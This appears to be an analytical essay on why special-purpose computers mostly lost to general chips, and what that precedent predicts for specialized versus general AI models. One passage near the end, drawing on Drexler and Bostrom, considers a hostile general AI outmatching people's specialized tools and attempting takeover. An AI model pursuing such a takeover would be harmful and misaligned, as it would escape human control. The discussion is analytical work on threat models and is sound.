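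The strongest evidence that sales volume mattered in its own right is that the workstation makers lost to chips that sold in larger numbers. These companies did not depend on Lisp, expert systems or subsidized sales to AI laboratories, and their processors were not specialized. PCs also had more software, which must have helped them in offices. Software is a weaker explanation for supercomputers, because many customers ran their own scientific programs and Linux was available for several kinds of processor, yet Intel's chips took over much of that market too.

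Symbolics had the same problem when it tried to move to commodity hardware. It put its Lisp chip on a board for Apple's Macintosh, and later based a product on the Alpha, one of the fastest microprocessors of the 1990s. The Macintosh did not become the leading platform, and the Alpha's owners eventually discontinued it. Weinreb concluded that Symbolics should have used Intel processors.

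## When has special-purpose hardware won?

Weinreb's advice to use Intel processors suited a time when those processors became about 50% faster every year. That pace slowed sharply around 2005. Since then, some special-purpose chips have kept their lead long enough to be worth building, but others introduced at almost the same time have failed.

### Heat and dark silicon

After 2005, the yearly gain of general-purpose chips on the SPECint tests fell from 52% to 22%, according to figures from Hennessy and Patterson that Thompson and Spanuth quote. A tenfold gain takes about 11.6 years at the slower rate, instead of 5.5. Speed per dollar, by the US government's price index, rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, it would grow about 50-fold at 48% a year but only about twofold at 8%. The index probably exaggerates the slowdown, but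 the SPECint figures, which measure speed alone, also show one.

The cause was the end of Dennard scaling. If engineers shrink a transistor by a factor of k but can't lower its voltage, it draws 1/k of the power at the same clock speed. But k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per square millimetre rises by a factor of k. A generation that doubles the number of transistors (k ≈ 1.4) then needs 40% more power without running any faster. If the cooling can't remove the extra heat, only about 70% of the transistors can work at once, and after two such generations only half can.

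Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. Voltages did keep falling a little, so the real effect was milder than in this example, but still large. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimated that a big chip with 5-nanometre transistors could do about 1,000 times the work of a small chip with 45-nanometre ones, or about 300 times with a power limit of 800 watts.

Special circuits became more attractive when designers could no longer power a whole chip at once, a problem known as dark silicon. A designer then loses little by giving some of the chip to a video decoder that is usually off, and the decoder uses much less energy than a general processor would for the same work. By 2018, general-purpose processors took up less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone's main chip.

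### Work that suits special hardware

Drawing on Hennessy and Patterson, Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make work suitable for a special-purpose chip:

- Parallelism: many of the calculations can happen at the same time.
- Regularity: the same steps come round in a predictable order.
- Locality: the chip needs few memory accesses for each calculation.
- Low precision: short numbers are accurate enough.

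Each property lets the designer leave something out. Regular work, for example, doesn't need the circuits a microprocessor uses to predict what a program will do next. Short numbers need smaller arithmetic units. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers. For addition, the saving is 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area.

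By this standard, Lisp was a poor choice for special hardware. A typical Lisp program follows pointers one at a time to unpredictable memory locations. Vector programs were parallel and regular, but many needed heavy memory traffic, and most used 64-bit numbers.

Neural networks often have all four properties. They consist mostly of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. They first benefited from the graphics processor (GPU), a chip designed to draw images for computer games by doing the same arithmetic on many points at once. Nvidia's P100 GPU could do 3,584 calculations in parallel, against 28 for a comparable Intel server processor, but ran at about a third of the clock speed. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network running on GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program.

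### Google's TPU

Google had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but it always concluded that the few suitable programs could run almost free on spare capacity. That changed in 2013, when a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition by neural networks would require Google to double its data centres.

Google designed, built and installed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months. Bell had thought that a supercomputer took three to seven years to develop. A competitor that gets 22% faster each year becomes only 1.3 times as fast in 15 months.

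The first TPU did only inference, which means running a network after training has fixed its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Its main part is a square grid of 256 × 256 units, each holding one weight. Input numbers enter from the side and move one place per clock cycle. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to a sum that it hands on. The chip can therefore fetch an input once and use it 256 times. The grid has 65,536 units, as many as the full Connection Machine had processors, and each does a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second:

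65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

Only 2% of the chip's area goes on control circuits.

Jouppi and colleagues compared one TPU with one Intel Haswell processor and one Nvidia K80 GPU chip on six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work.

| Kind of network | Share of TPU use | Speed against the Intel processor | Speed against the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
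| Fully connected (two networks) | 61% | 41 and 18.5 times | 16.7 and 60 times |
| LSTM, used for sequences such as text (two) | 29% | 3.5 and 1.2 times | 8 times and equal |
| Convolutional, used for images (two) | 5% | 40 and 71 times | 25 and 26 times |

On average, weighted by actual use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Intel processor and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Both the TPU and the GPU had 28-nanometre transistors, so the TPU's lead over the GPU came from its design, not a newer manufacturing process.

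Some of the TPU's lead came from one program's requirement to answer almost every request within 7 milliseconds. Intel's processor and the GPU work most efficiently on large batches of requests, which take too long to collect and process. Within the time limit, those two chips reached only about 40% of their best speed, while the TPU reached 80% of its own.

All these figures come from Google, and some of its choices helped the TPU. The team switched off a mode that raises the GPU's clock speed, because running it continuously would have needed more power and cooling. It also left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPU, which lacked the memory error protection that Google required. The often-quoted gain of 30 to 80 times in speed per watt excludes the power used by the server that each TPU plugs into. With the server included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the Intel machine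 and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU machine. Even these leads are far bigger than those of most Lisp machines.

Slow memory limited the TPU, as it had limited the killer micros. On four of the six networks, the chip spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive. It averaged about 21 trillion operations a second, out of a maximum of 92 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the TPU would have run roughly three times as fast with the GPU's faster memory.

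Google also avoided two problems that had hurt earlier makers. It was its own customer, so it knew how many chips it would use before it designed them. Its neural networks were also only 100 to 1,500 lines long, written in a programming system that could produce code for either GPUs or TPUs. Rewriting the longest one completely would have cost $16,500 at Thompson and Spanuth's $11 a line. The rest of each application stayed on ordinary servers.

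### Anton's thousandfold head start

D. E. Shaw Research builds supercomputers called Anton for one calculation, molecular dynamics, which simulates how the atoms of a protein or drug move. The computer calculates the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny step, and repeats. Each step covers a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), but many important biological changes take around a millisecond, so simulating one takes about a trillion steps.

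"History is littered with the corpses of specialized machines," wrote Shaw, Deneroff and colleagues (2007) in *Anton, a Special-Purpose Machine for Molecular Dynamics Simulation*, naming Lisp machines first. They expected commodity hardware to become ten times as fast during the five years they would spend developing Anton. But they expected Anton to be over 1,000 times as fast as anything available when they began, which would still leave it a hundredfold lead.

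That forecast was about right. The first Anton machine, with 512 special chips, started work in October 2008. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, by Shaw, Dror and colleagues, reported speeds above 15 microseconds of simulated time per day, roughly 100 times what the best software typically achieved on the fastest general-purpose machines. Anton simulated one protein for 1,031 microseconds, while the longest comparable simulation before it had covered 10. That run takes about ten weeks at 15 microseconds a day, and would take almost 19 years at a hundredth of that speed.

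A laboratory couldn't get the same result by buying more PCs, because each step of a long simulation depends on the one before, so the computer can't work on different stretches of time at once. The Folding@Home project had used as many as 200,000 volunteers' PCs, but each ran its own short simulation. In most other markets, a special chip is hard to justify because buyers can use many general chips side by side instead.

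Speeding up the most demanding part of the program was not enough either. Calculating forces between nearby atoms took 64% of the time on an ordinary processor, so by Amdahl's law, eliminating that calculation entirely would have made the program only 2.8 times as fast. Anton's team therefore changed the method to shift more of the work to these calculations, which Anton's fixed circuits perform very quickly. The change made an ordinary processor take about twice as long, but it cut Anton's time per step from 39 to 15 microseconds.

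The company has since designed two successors. Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021), in *The Anton 3 ASIC*, compare the three chips.

| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design sent to the factory | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Manufacturing generation | 90 nanometres | 40 nanometres | 7 nanometres |
| Transistors | 0.2 billion | 2 billion | 31.8 billion |
| Circuits for forces between pairs of atoms | 32 | 76 | 528 |

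GPUs also became much better at this work. A researcher who had followed Anton's results told The Next Platform that GPUs may have closed some of the gap with Anton 2 (*Anton Sequel Makes Stronger Case for Custom Supercomputing*). But *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) again reported a lead of more than 100 times over any other available supercomputer. The company was comparing its own machine with other people's, but ordinary differences in testing can't explain such a large lead.

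Few companies could have paid for Anton. If its chip had cost $30 million to design, as in Thompson and Spanuth's model, the design cost spread over one 512-chip machine would have been nearly $59,000 per chip. The founder, David Shaw, had become a billionaire by starting a hedge fund (Jani, 2021, *Anton 3 Cracks Molecular Dynamics*). Customers could buy the first two models or rent time on them, but the project probably didn't depend on that income the way Symbolics depended on selling Lisp machines.

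### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners earn money by being the first to solve a puzzle, which they can do only by trying huge numbers of possible answers. Each attempt runs the same fixed formula, SHA-256, needs almost no data from memory, and doesn't depend on any other attempt. These properties make mining unusually well suited to a special-purpose chip.

Bitcoin miners started with ordinary processors, then moved to GPUs, then to chips that customers can rewire (FPGAs), and finally to chips that only mine. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the best mining chips did about 600,000 times as much work per square millimetre as an early AMD desktop processor. The mining chips had improved almost 600-fold over a few years, so by the same measure the first of them must have been about 1,000 times as good as the desktop processor. A general-purpose chip improving 52% a year would take more than 16 years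 to close that gap.

Miners also had an unusually strong reason to keep buying new chips. Electricity was their main cost, so they replaced working chips with more efficient ones. In one 15-month period, the makers of mining chips moved from 110-nanometre to 28-nanometre transistors, much faster than the pace of Moore's law. Miners also had no old software to rewrite and no second use for the chips to worry about, a combination of conditions that few other markets share.

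### Cell and ClearSpeed

Some special-purpose designs failed even after general-purpose chips began improving more slowly. Cell, the PlayStation 3 processor, lasted only three years. ClearSpeed Technology, which built highly parallel chips, had to shrink after three years because it sold too few chips, according to Thompson and Spanuth. In 2004–2008, general-purpose chips gained 29% a year in speed per dollar. At that rate, they would have needed nine years to catch up with a design that had a tenfold lead, so they could not have done it in three.

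Cell was hard to program, but so were GPUs at first. Almost every computer had a GPU, but for years only determined programmers used them for anything except graphics. Nvidia created a programming language, CUDA, to make other uses easier. It could afford to wait for CUDA to catch on because sales to gamers paid for each new generation of chips.

Games also paid for Cell. It may have fared differently from Nvidia's chips because a games console keeps much the same processor for years, so that every game runs on every console. PlayStation sales could pay for one Cell design, but they gave its makers less reason than Nvidia had to release a faster version every year or two.

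### The accelerator wall

Even a successful special-purpose chip may not keep improving for long. Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected data on four kinds of accelerator and divided each chip's gain by the gain that its better transistors alone should have produced. The result is the contribution of design, including software. Mining chips became 510 times as fast per square millimetre between the 130- and 16-nanometre generations. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, so design contributed a factor of only about 1.7 (510/307).

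| Work | Total gain in speed | Gain from design | Further gain projected with 5-nanometre transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips | 510 times | 1.7 times | 2 to 20 times |
| Video decoding chips | 64 times | None in the fastest chips | 3 to 130 times |
| Graphics on GPUs | 16 times | 1 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 2.5 times |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | About 23 times | Up to 6 times | 2.1 to 3.4 times |

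They conclude that specialization gives a large gain once, when a computation moves to a new kind of chip. After that, designers run out of new ways to arrange the same calculation, and further progress depends on better manufacturing. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, they call it a paradox that a computation has to be stable and well understood before anyone will pay for a special chip, but such computations also leave the least room for better designs.

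The projections in the table are less convincing than the history. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last generation, and chipmakers have since gone further. The projected ranges are also very wide. Image recognition, the youngest of the four fields, gained the most from design because researchers were still inventing better methods. AI methods have kept changing since then.

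If transistors stopped improving altogether, a special-purpose chip with a tenfold lead might never get any better, but commodity microprocessors would stall too and have great difficulty catching up. A slowdown that affects special-purpose chips first is a bigger threat to their owners. According to *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026), specialization did well in the past decade because transistors kept shrinking while voltages stalled, and now the shrinking is slowing too.

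### Where the volume came from

Before 2010, only a handful of the TOP500 supercomputers had accelerators. The share of newly added systems that had them then rose by about three percentage points a year. In 2018, for the first time, accelerators provided more of the list's added speed than general-purpose processors did. Most of these accelerators were Nvidia GPUs, according to The Next Platform. In 2025, the three fastest machines, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, did most of their arithmetic on GPUs.

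GPUs benefited from being less specialized than TPUs, because their makers could sell similar designs for games, scientific simulation and AI. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than quadrupled from 2015 to 2017, and about half of those sales came from neural networks. Google reported that its second TPU, from 2017, trained a large translation model eight times as fast as the leading GPUs of the day. But Nvidia added circuits for neural networks, called Tensor Cores, to its next generation of GPUs. This let Nvidia offer much of the benefit of an AI-only chip and keep its other customers, the same strategy Intel had used with vector instructions.

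AI-only chips did not disappear as a result. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, along with Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's AI chips. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a million chips is enough to justify designing a specialized chip that is only twice as fast as general chips, even when general chips improve quickly. A new TPU costs more to design than they assumed, but neither Thinking Machines nor Cray could have hoped for an order this large from a single customer.

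Most of the winners still depended on high volume. GPUs sold for games and later for AI, phones provided a large market for their special circuits, and buyers of mining chips kept replacing them. TPUs began with one very large customer, Google itself, and the work they do has become one of the largest uses of computers. Unlike in the 1980s, a single kind of calculation can now support its own mass market.

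Anton is the real exception, and its most serious new competitor is an AI chip. *Breaking the mold* (2024) reports a molecular dynamics simulation of 200,000 atoms running at up to 1.144 million steps a second on the Wafer Scale Engine, a giant processor from the AI company Cerebras. Cerebras (2024) said this was 748 times as fast as was possible on Frontier, and that the chip also outperformed Anton 3.

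The two machines did different work. The Cerebras simulation used a model of materials in which only nearby atoms affect each other, whereas Anton also has to calculate electrical forces that reach across the whole simulation. Tomas Oppelstrup, who worked on an earlier version at Lawrence Livermore before joining Cerebras, made a more modest claim in LLNL's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip*. He said the team had come close to the speed of dedicated machines on a computer that was easier to program for other things. If that also proves possible for proteins, Anton will have lost its lead to a chip that other customers paid to develop.

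## What would the precedent predict for specialized and general AI systems?

Specialized AI models may face the kind of competition that Anton now faces from Cerebras. Developers train, tune or build a specialized model for a single domain or task, such as reading X-rays. A general model gets broad training, and people use it for many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of what general-purpose AI does, such as producing text, images, video and audio, and performing actions on a computer.

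If AI follows the pattern of the 1980s and 1990s, specialized models will lose their markets in four steps:

1. A general model sells to customers in many fields, and a specialized model to customers in one.
2. The developer with more customers has more money to invest.
3. The investment makes general models improve faster than specialized ones, even in the specialists' own fields.
4. Whatever lead a specialized model starts with, the faster-improving general models eventually overtake it.

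General models clearly have more potential customers and attract more investment. But the argument also assumes that this investment improves general models in every field, and that makers of specialized models can't use the improvements. Both assumptions held fairly well for microprocessors. A faster Intel chip ran most programs faster, and Symbolics could not turn one into a Lisp chip.

### The comparison with early computers

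The brain researcher Jeff Hawkins expects intelligent machines to become universal, just as universal computers replaced the special-purpose ones of the mid-twentieth century, according to *Most intelligent machines will be universal*, a reader's note on his book *A Thousand Brains*.

That change came earlier than the one that ruined Symbolics and had a different cause. Stored-program computers won because they could switch jobs without rewiring, whereas Lisp machines lost because commodity microprocessors were cheaper and improved faster. Hawkins's comparison therefore supports the same conclusion as the four-step argument, but for different economic reasons. The note's author calls the prediction dubious, citing the TPU as a sign that computing is becoming more specialized again, and adds that specialized models are easy to make because models are much more malleable than hardware.

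What counts as general can also change. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that people considered graphics processors specialized while data-parallel programs were a special case, and saw them as programmable hardware once such programs became mainstream. Language models similarly began as components of speech recognizers and translation programs, and developers only later found that one model could do many other jobs. If people relabel every very successful specialized product as general, the prediction that general systems win can never fail. A fair test requires deciding beforehand which models count as specialized.

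### Sutton and the chess machine

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation work best by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as the main way to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Makers of special-purpose computers had a similar problem when they planned products by comparison with the general-purpose chips then available.

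One of Sutton's examples is the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, while the winning program relied on massive, deep search. Sutton also mentions that the program used special hardware. Its method was general, but it was a specialized AI system running on a special-purpose computer.

*The Case for Artificial Manifold Intelligence*, a forum post in favour of specialized models, calls Sutton's essay the strongest theoretical objection to them, but replies that developers can apply a general method to a narrow job. They can fine-tune an existing model, training it further on narrower data, without writing down an expert's rules. Sutton's lesson therefore counts against the expert systems of the 1980s, but it doesn't settle whether a model trained for one job will lose to a model trained for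 many. To conclude that it will, one must also assume that training on many subjects makes a model better at each of them.

### Hooker's lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) discusses the Connection Machine and Lisp, but uses them to explain why some research ideas succeed. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

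Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large multiplications involved. Hooker writes that most of the special machines, including the Connection Machine, favoured logic programming. Some later chips did suit neural networks, but every new version needed custom silicon, and without a consumer market there were too few users to pay for it. GPUs, which gamers had paid for, solved the problem. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

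Hooker agrees that general-purpose chips could quickly overtake special hardware. She treats chess as an exception, because the prestige of beating a human champion attracted corporate sponsors. But her account suggests that a winning design may not be the best one. Today's AI chips suit today's neural networks, which puts researchers with different ideas at a disadvantage. For example, capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

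This puts unusual designs at a disadvantage, but not necessarily specialized models. A model for reading X-rays benefits from the same chips as a chatbot if it does the same kind of arithmetic.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected a much larger role for specialization. He proposed that AI would grow into a collection of services, each good at certain tasks. Together, these services could do everything people expect of a general AI, including developing new services.

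He argued that no single service needs every ability. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations separately and at the same time because the subjects have little to do with one another, and he thought machine learning would work similarly. He found it implausible that training one system by trial and error was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He also cited a 2017 translation program that could send each piece of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small networks. During training, the networks came to specialize in different aspects of language without anyone assigning those roles.

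The translation program also supports the opposite view, because its specialists developed inside one model. A developer could train such a model as a whole and sell it as one general product.

Drexler wrote that it was hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge, and the general models of 2026 have made that much easier to imagine. But his proposal allowed for broad services as well as narrow ones, and for a service that coordinates the others behind a single interface. If a general model answers a weather question by running a forecasting model, the customer sees one general system, although a specialized model did the main calculation. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) calls this orchestration and distinguishes it from replacement.

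Other people still argue for specialization. The company Samaya AI predicted in 2023 that specialized systems would handle most well-defined, high-value workflows. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should stop pursuing generality. But it proposes that they pursue an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. A company could sell such a system in every field, so the system would have the main commercial advantage of a general model.

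### How the hardware conditions apply to AI

A special-purpose computer's prospects depended on its lead over general chips, how fast those chips improved, the number of users, the fixed cost and the cost of switching. All five factors have counterparts in AI.

The size of a lead is harder to state for models than for computers. If a specialized model gets 98% of answers right and a general one gets 96%, the specialized model is about 1.02 times as accurate but makes half as many errors. *The Illusion of Replacement* points out that a model can match a specialist's accuracy and still need more training examples, cost more to run or be harder to deploy. Sun's workstations took customers from Symbolics by being good enough at a lower price, but in AI the specialist may be cheaper, because a model built for one task can be small.

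General models improve faster in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on work that requires judgment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Microprocessors also improved unevenly, with memory bandwidth lagging behind speed.

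AI systems may be improving partly because they help with AI research, as well as because of investment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If so, having the best general models may help developers improve them faster. This would strengthen the argument from hardware, at least in fields where such research helps.

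The number of users is the condition that applies most directly to AI. One general model can serve programmers, lawyers and students, while a legal model serves only lawyers. The exceptions should apply too. Demand for a single job can be large enough to pay for a specialized product, as it was with neural networks and the TPU, and a rich owner can pay for a product with hardly any market, as David Shaw did with Anton.

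Fixed costs have risen steeply. In 2020 Hooker cited an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the data, labour and computing needed to develop a leading general system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a general model costs $500 million to develop and has 100 million users, its fixed cost is $5 per user. A specialized model that costs $20 million and has 10,000 users would have a fixed cost of $2,000 per user.

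Switching from a specialized AI system to a general one is probably easier than switching computers was. A laboratory that bought a Connection Machine had to rewrite its programs, while a general model takes instructions in ordinary language, so a customer can often try one in an afternoon. Checking whether its answers are reliable enough costs more, and takes much longer for medical diagnoses than for routine letters. Easy switching doesn't always favour general models, since customers can also easily go back to a specialized system that has improved.

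These conditions suggest that general models will first displace specialized systems that are only slightly better than them, in fields where answers are easy to check. Specialized systems should last longest where they are much cheaper to run, or where progress depends on judgments that developers can't easily test.

### A fourfold lead on METR's measure

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

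Suppose a specialized programming model has a fourfold lead, a time horizon of 108 hours when the best general model has 27. General models have to double twice to catch up, which takes

3.6 × log₂ 4 = 7.2 months

The table compares this pace with that of microprocessors.

| Lead | At the chips' rate of 52% a year | At METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 3.3 years | 7 months |
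| 10 times | 5.5 years | 12 months |
| 100 times | 11 years | 24 months |

Development time matters more at this pace. If the company planned its fourfold lead six months before release, the lead would shrink to about 1.3 times by release and last only another five weeks.

A time horizon leaves out the price of completing the task, so it doesn't measure performance per dollar. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have increasingly come from further training after a model's initial training and from more computation each time someone uses it. If a model doubles its time horizon by using four times as much computation per task, it can do harder work, but its easy work may be no cheaper. An insurance company that has to sort a million claims a day needs a lower price per claim and gains little from a model that can work on one problem for 27 hours.

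Doubling the time horizon also doesn't necessarily double a system's value. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size the way a thermometer does, so a small gain on a benchmark can correspond to a large gain in usefulness or almost none. A chip that is twice as fast finishes about twice as many jobs in an hour, but doubling a time horizon from four hours to eight may make no difference to someone whose tasks take ten minutes and be essential to someone whose tasks take a full day. Succeeding half the time is also far too unreliable for many jobs, such as running a payroll.

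So the seven months apply to a lead measured by the difficulty of software tasks. A specialist's lead in price could last much longer or disappear sooner.

### Tuning the newest general model

Symbolics had to pay for its own new processor to keep up with general-purpose chips, but a company that makes a specialized AI model can start from the newest general model, if that model's developer allows it, and tune it on examples from one field. The specialized model then gets most of the general model's progress. As long as both improve at the same rate, the specialized model keeps its lead in that field.

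In practice, tuning takes time and general models improve in jumps. Suppose a new general model comes out every six months with 3.2 times the time horizon of the last, and tuning takes three months. If tuning multiplies the horizon by four on the specialist's tasks, the old tuned model still has about 1.3 times the horizon of the new general one when it comes out, and a new tuned version restores the fourfold lead three months later. If tuning only doubles the horizon, the specialist is behind for the first three months of every cycle and ahead for the next three. Customers might then decide that the specialized model isn't worth using.

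The benefit of tuning could also shrink as general models improve, particularly if their developers train them on similar examples. If a company tunes somebody else's model, its competitors can buy the same model, just as Thinking Machines' competitors could buy the same SPARC chips. The company therefore needs better data, better software or closer ties to its customers.

Tuning changes the prediction more than anything else. The hardware precedent still suggests that specialized models built from scratch will struggle, because each has to recover its whole development cost from one field. Tuned models share most of that cost with every other user of the general model, so they could remain common indefinitely. Their sales would also bring money to the general model's developer, whereas Symbolics' early sales brought none to Intel.

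### Data that general models don't learn from

Some specialized models depend on data that general models aren't trained on. The TechRadar opinion article *Building the case for specialized AI* gives the examples of a quarrying company that plans its blasts around the local geology and a conservation group that maps peatland erosion from aerial images. A general model trained on everything published about quarries can still lack information about the rock in a particular one. Microprocessors didn't have this limitation, because a faster chip could run a customer's program without being trained on the customer's data.

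The article doesn't measure how large the advantage is, and general models can sometimes overcome it. A customer can include its data with a question to a general model. That may be enough if the data fill a few pages, but probably not if the model has to learn the skill from millions of measurements. The developer of a general model can also buy the data. So a specialist is safest when the data are extensive, hard to collect and held by someone who won't sell them.

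Even then, the specialized model's only advantage may be its data. *The Illusion of Replacement* notes that a general model may match a specialized one because it has information the specialized one lacks, and vice versa. The quarry could tune a general model on its own blasting records and might get better results than from a model built only for quarries. A model built from scratch has a stronger case if general models can't handle its kind of data well, or if it has to be very cheap or fast.

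### Narrow tools against a general AI

A general AI's power over people would depend partly on whether their specialized tools keep up with it. Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "superpowers". An AI has a superpower only if its abilities in an area such as hacking or strategic planning substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. If specialized tools stay as good as general AI in each of these areas, people who have them could resist a hostile AI, and Drexler argues that a world that had prepared strong defences in advance need not be vulnerable to a takeover. If general AI pulls ahead in every area at once, people with only specialized tools would be outmatched and would also have to coordinate those tools themselves. Tuning could narrow the gap, but only if people have access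 to general models about as good as the one they are trying to resist.

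## Have general AI models overtaken specialized ones?

The best general models now match or beat most specialized ones on tests of programming, mathematics and medical knowledge. Specialized systems still lead in hurricane forecasting, protein structure prediction, chess and driving. The programming results are the easiest to interpret because OpenAI tried both kinds of model on the same problems.

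### The informatics olympiad of 2024

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. Recent contests had six problems worth up to 100 points each. Entrants earned partial credit for solving parts of a problem and could submit up to 50 attempts per problem.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a system OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, and trained it further on hard programming problems. Engineers then added a hand-designed strategy. Under this strategy, the system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, invented test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups to choose 50 programs to submit.

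Under the contest's rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 programs chosen at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model, without the hand-designed strategy. The model generated about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. They scored 395.64, enough for gold. During training, o3 had learned its own checking method. It often wrote a second, simpler and slower program and compared the two programs' answers.

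OpenAI also estimated ratings for these systems on CodeForces, a website that holds programming contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1, general | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, general | 2,724 | 99.8th |

Extra training on programming added 134 rating points, and the hand-designed strategy added another 407. The next general model was rated 510 points higher than that. Under the site's rating formula, a contestant with a 510-point lead over another should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

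OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and on newer data, so the comparison doesn't show whether general training beats specialized training for the same money. But buyers of Lisp machines compared the products on sale, not what equal budgets could produce. The contest took place in September 2024 and OpenAI published o3's score the following February, so the specialized system's lead lasted five months at most.

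### Tuning a stronger model for the 2026 contest

Tuned models have since become much better at these contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA tuned its general model Nemotron-3-Ultra on solutions written by another general model, GLM-5.2. The tuned model ran live during IOI 2026, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and used up to 760 GPUs.

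OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, did better on the same problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) reports that it scored 562 in an ordinary coding agent, which is software that lets a model read files and run code, and the full 600 when a separate session reviewed each program the model wrote and sent it back for repair. The researchers tested it after the contest, not under live conditions, so its lead over NVIDIA's system is only suggestive.

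The NVIDIA team's tests on earlier problems give a better idea of what tuning adds. The table shows the percentage scored with one attempt at each problem. The ICPC is a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard contest problems. "Active parameters" are the adjustable numbers a model uses to produce each piece of text, and the cost of running the model is roughly proportional to how many there are.

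| Model | Kind | Active parameters | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General | 3 billion | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | Tuned | 3 billion | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General | 55 billion | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | Tuned | 55 billion | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | – | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
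| GLM-5.2 | General | – | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

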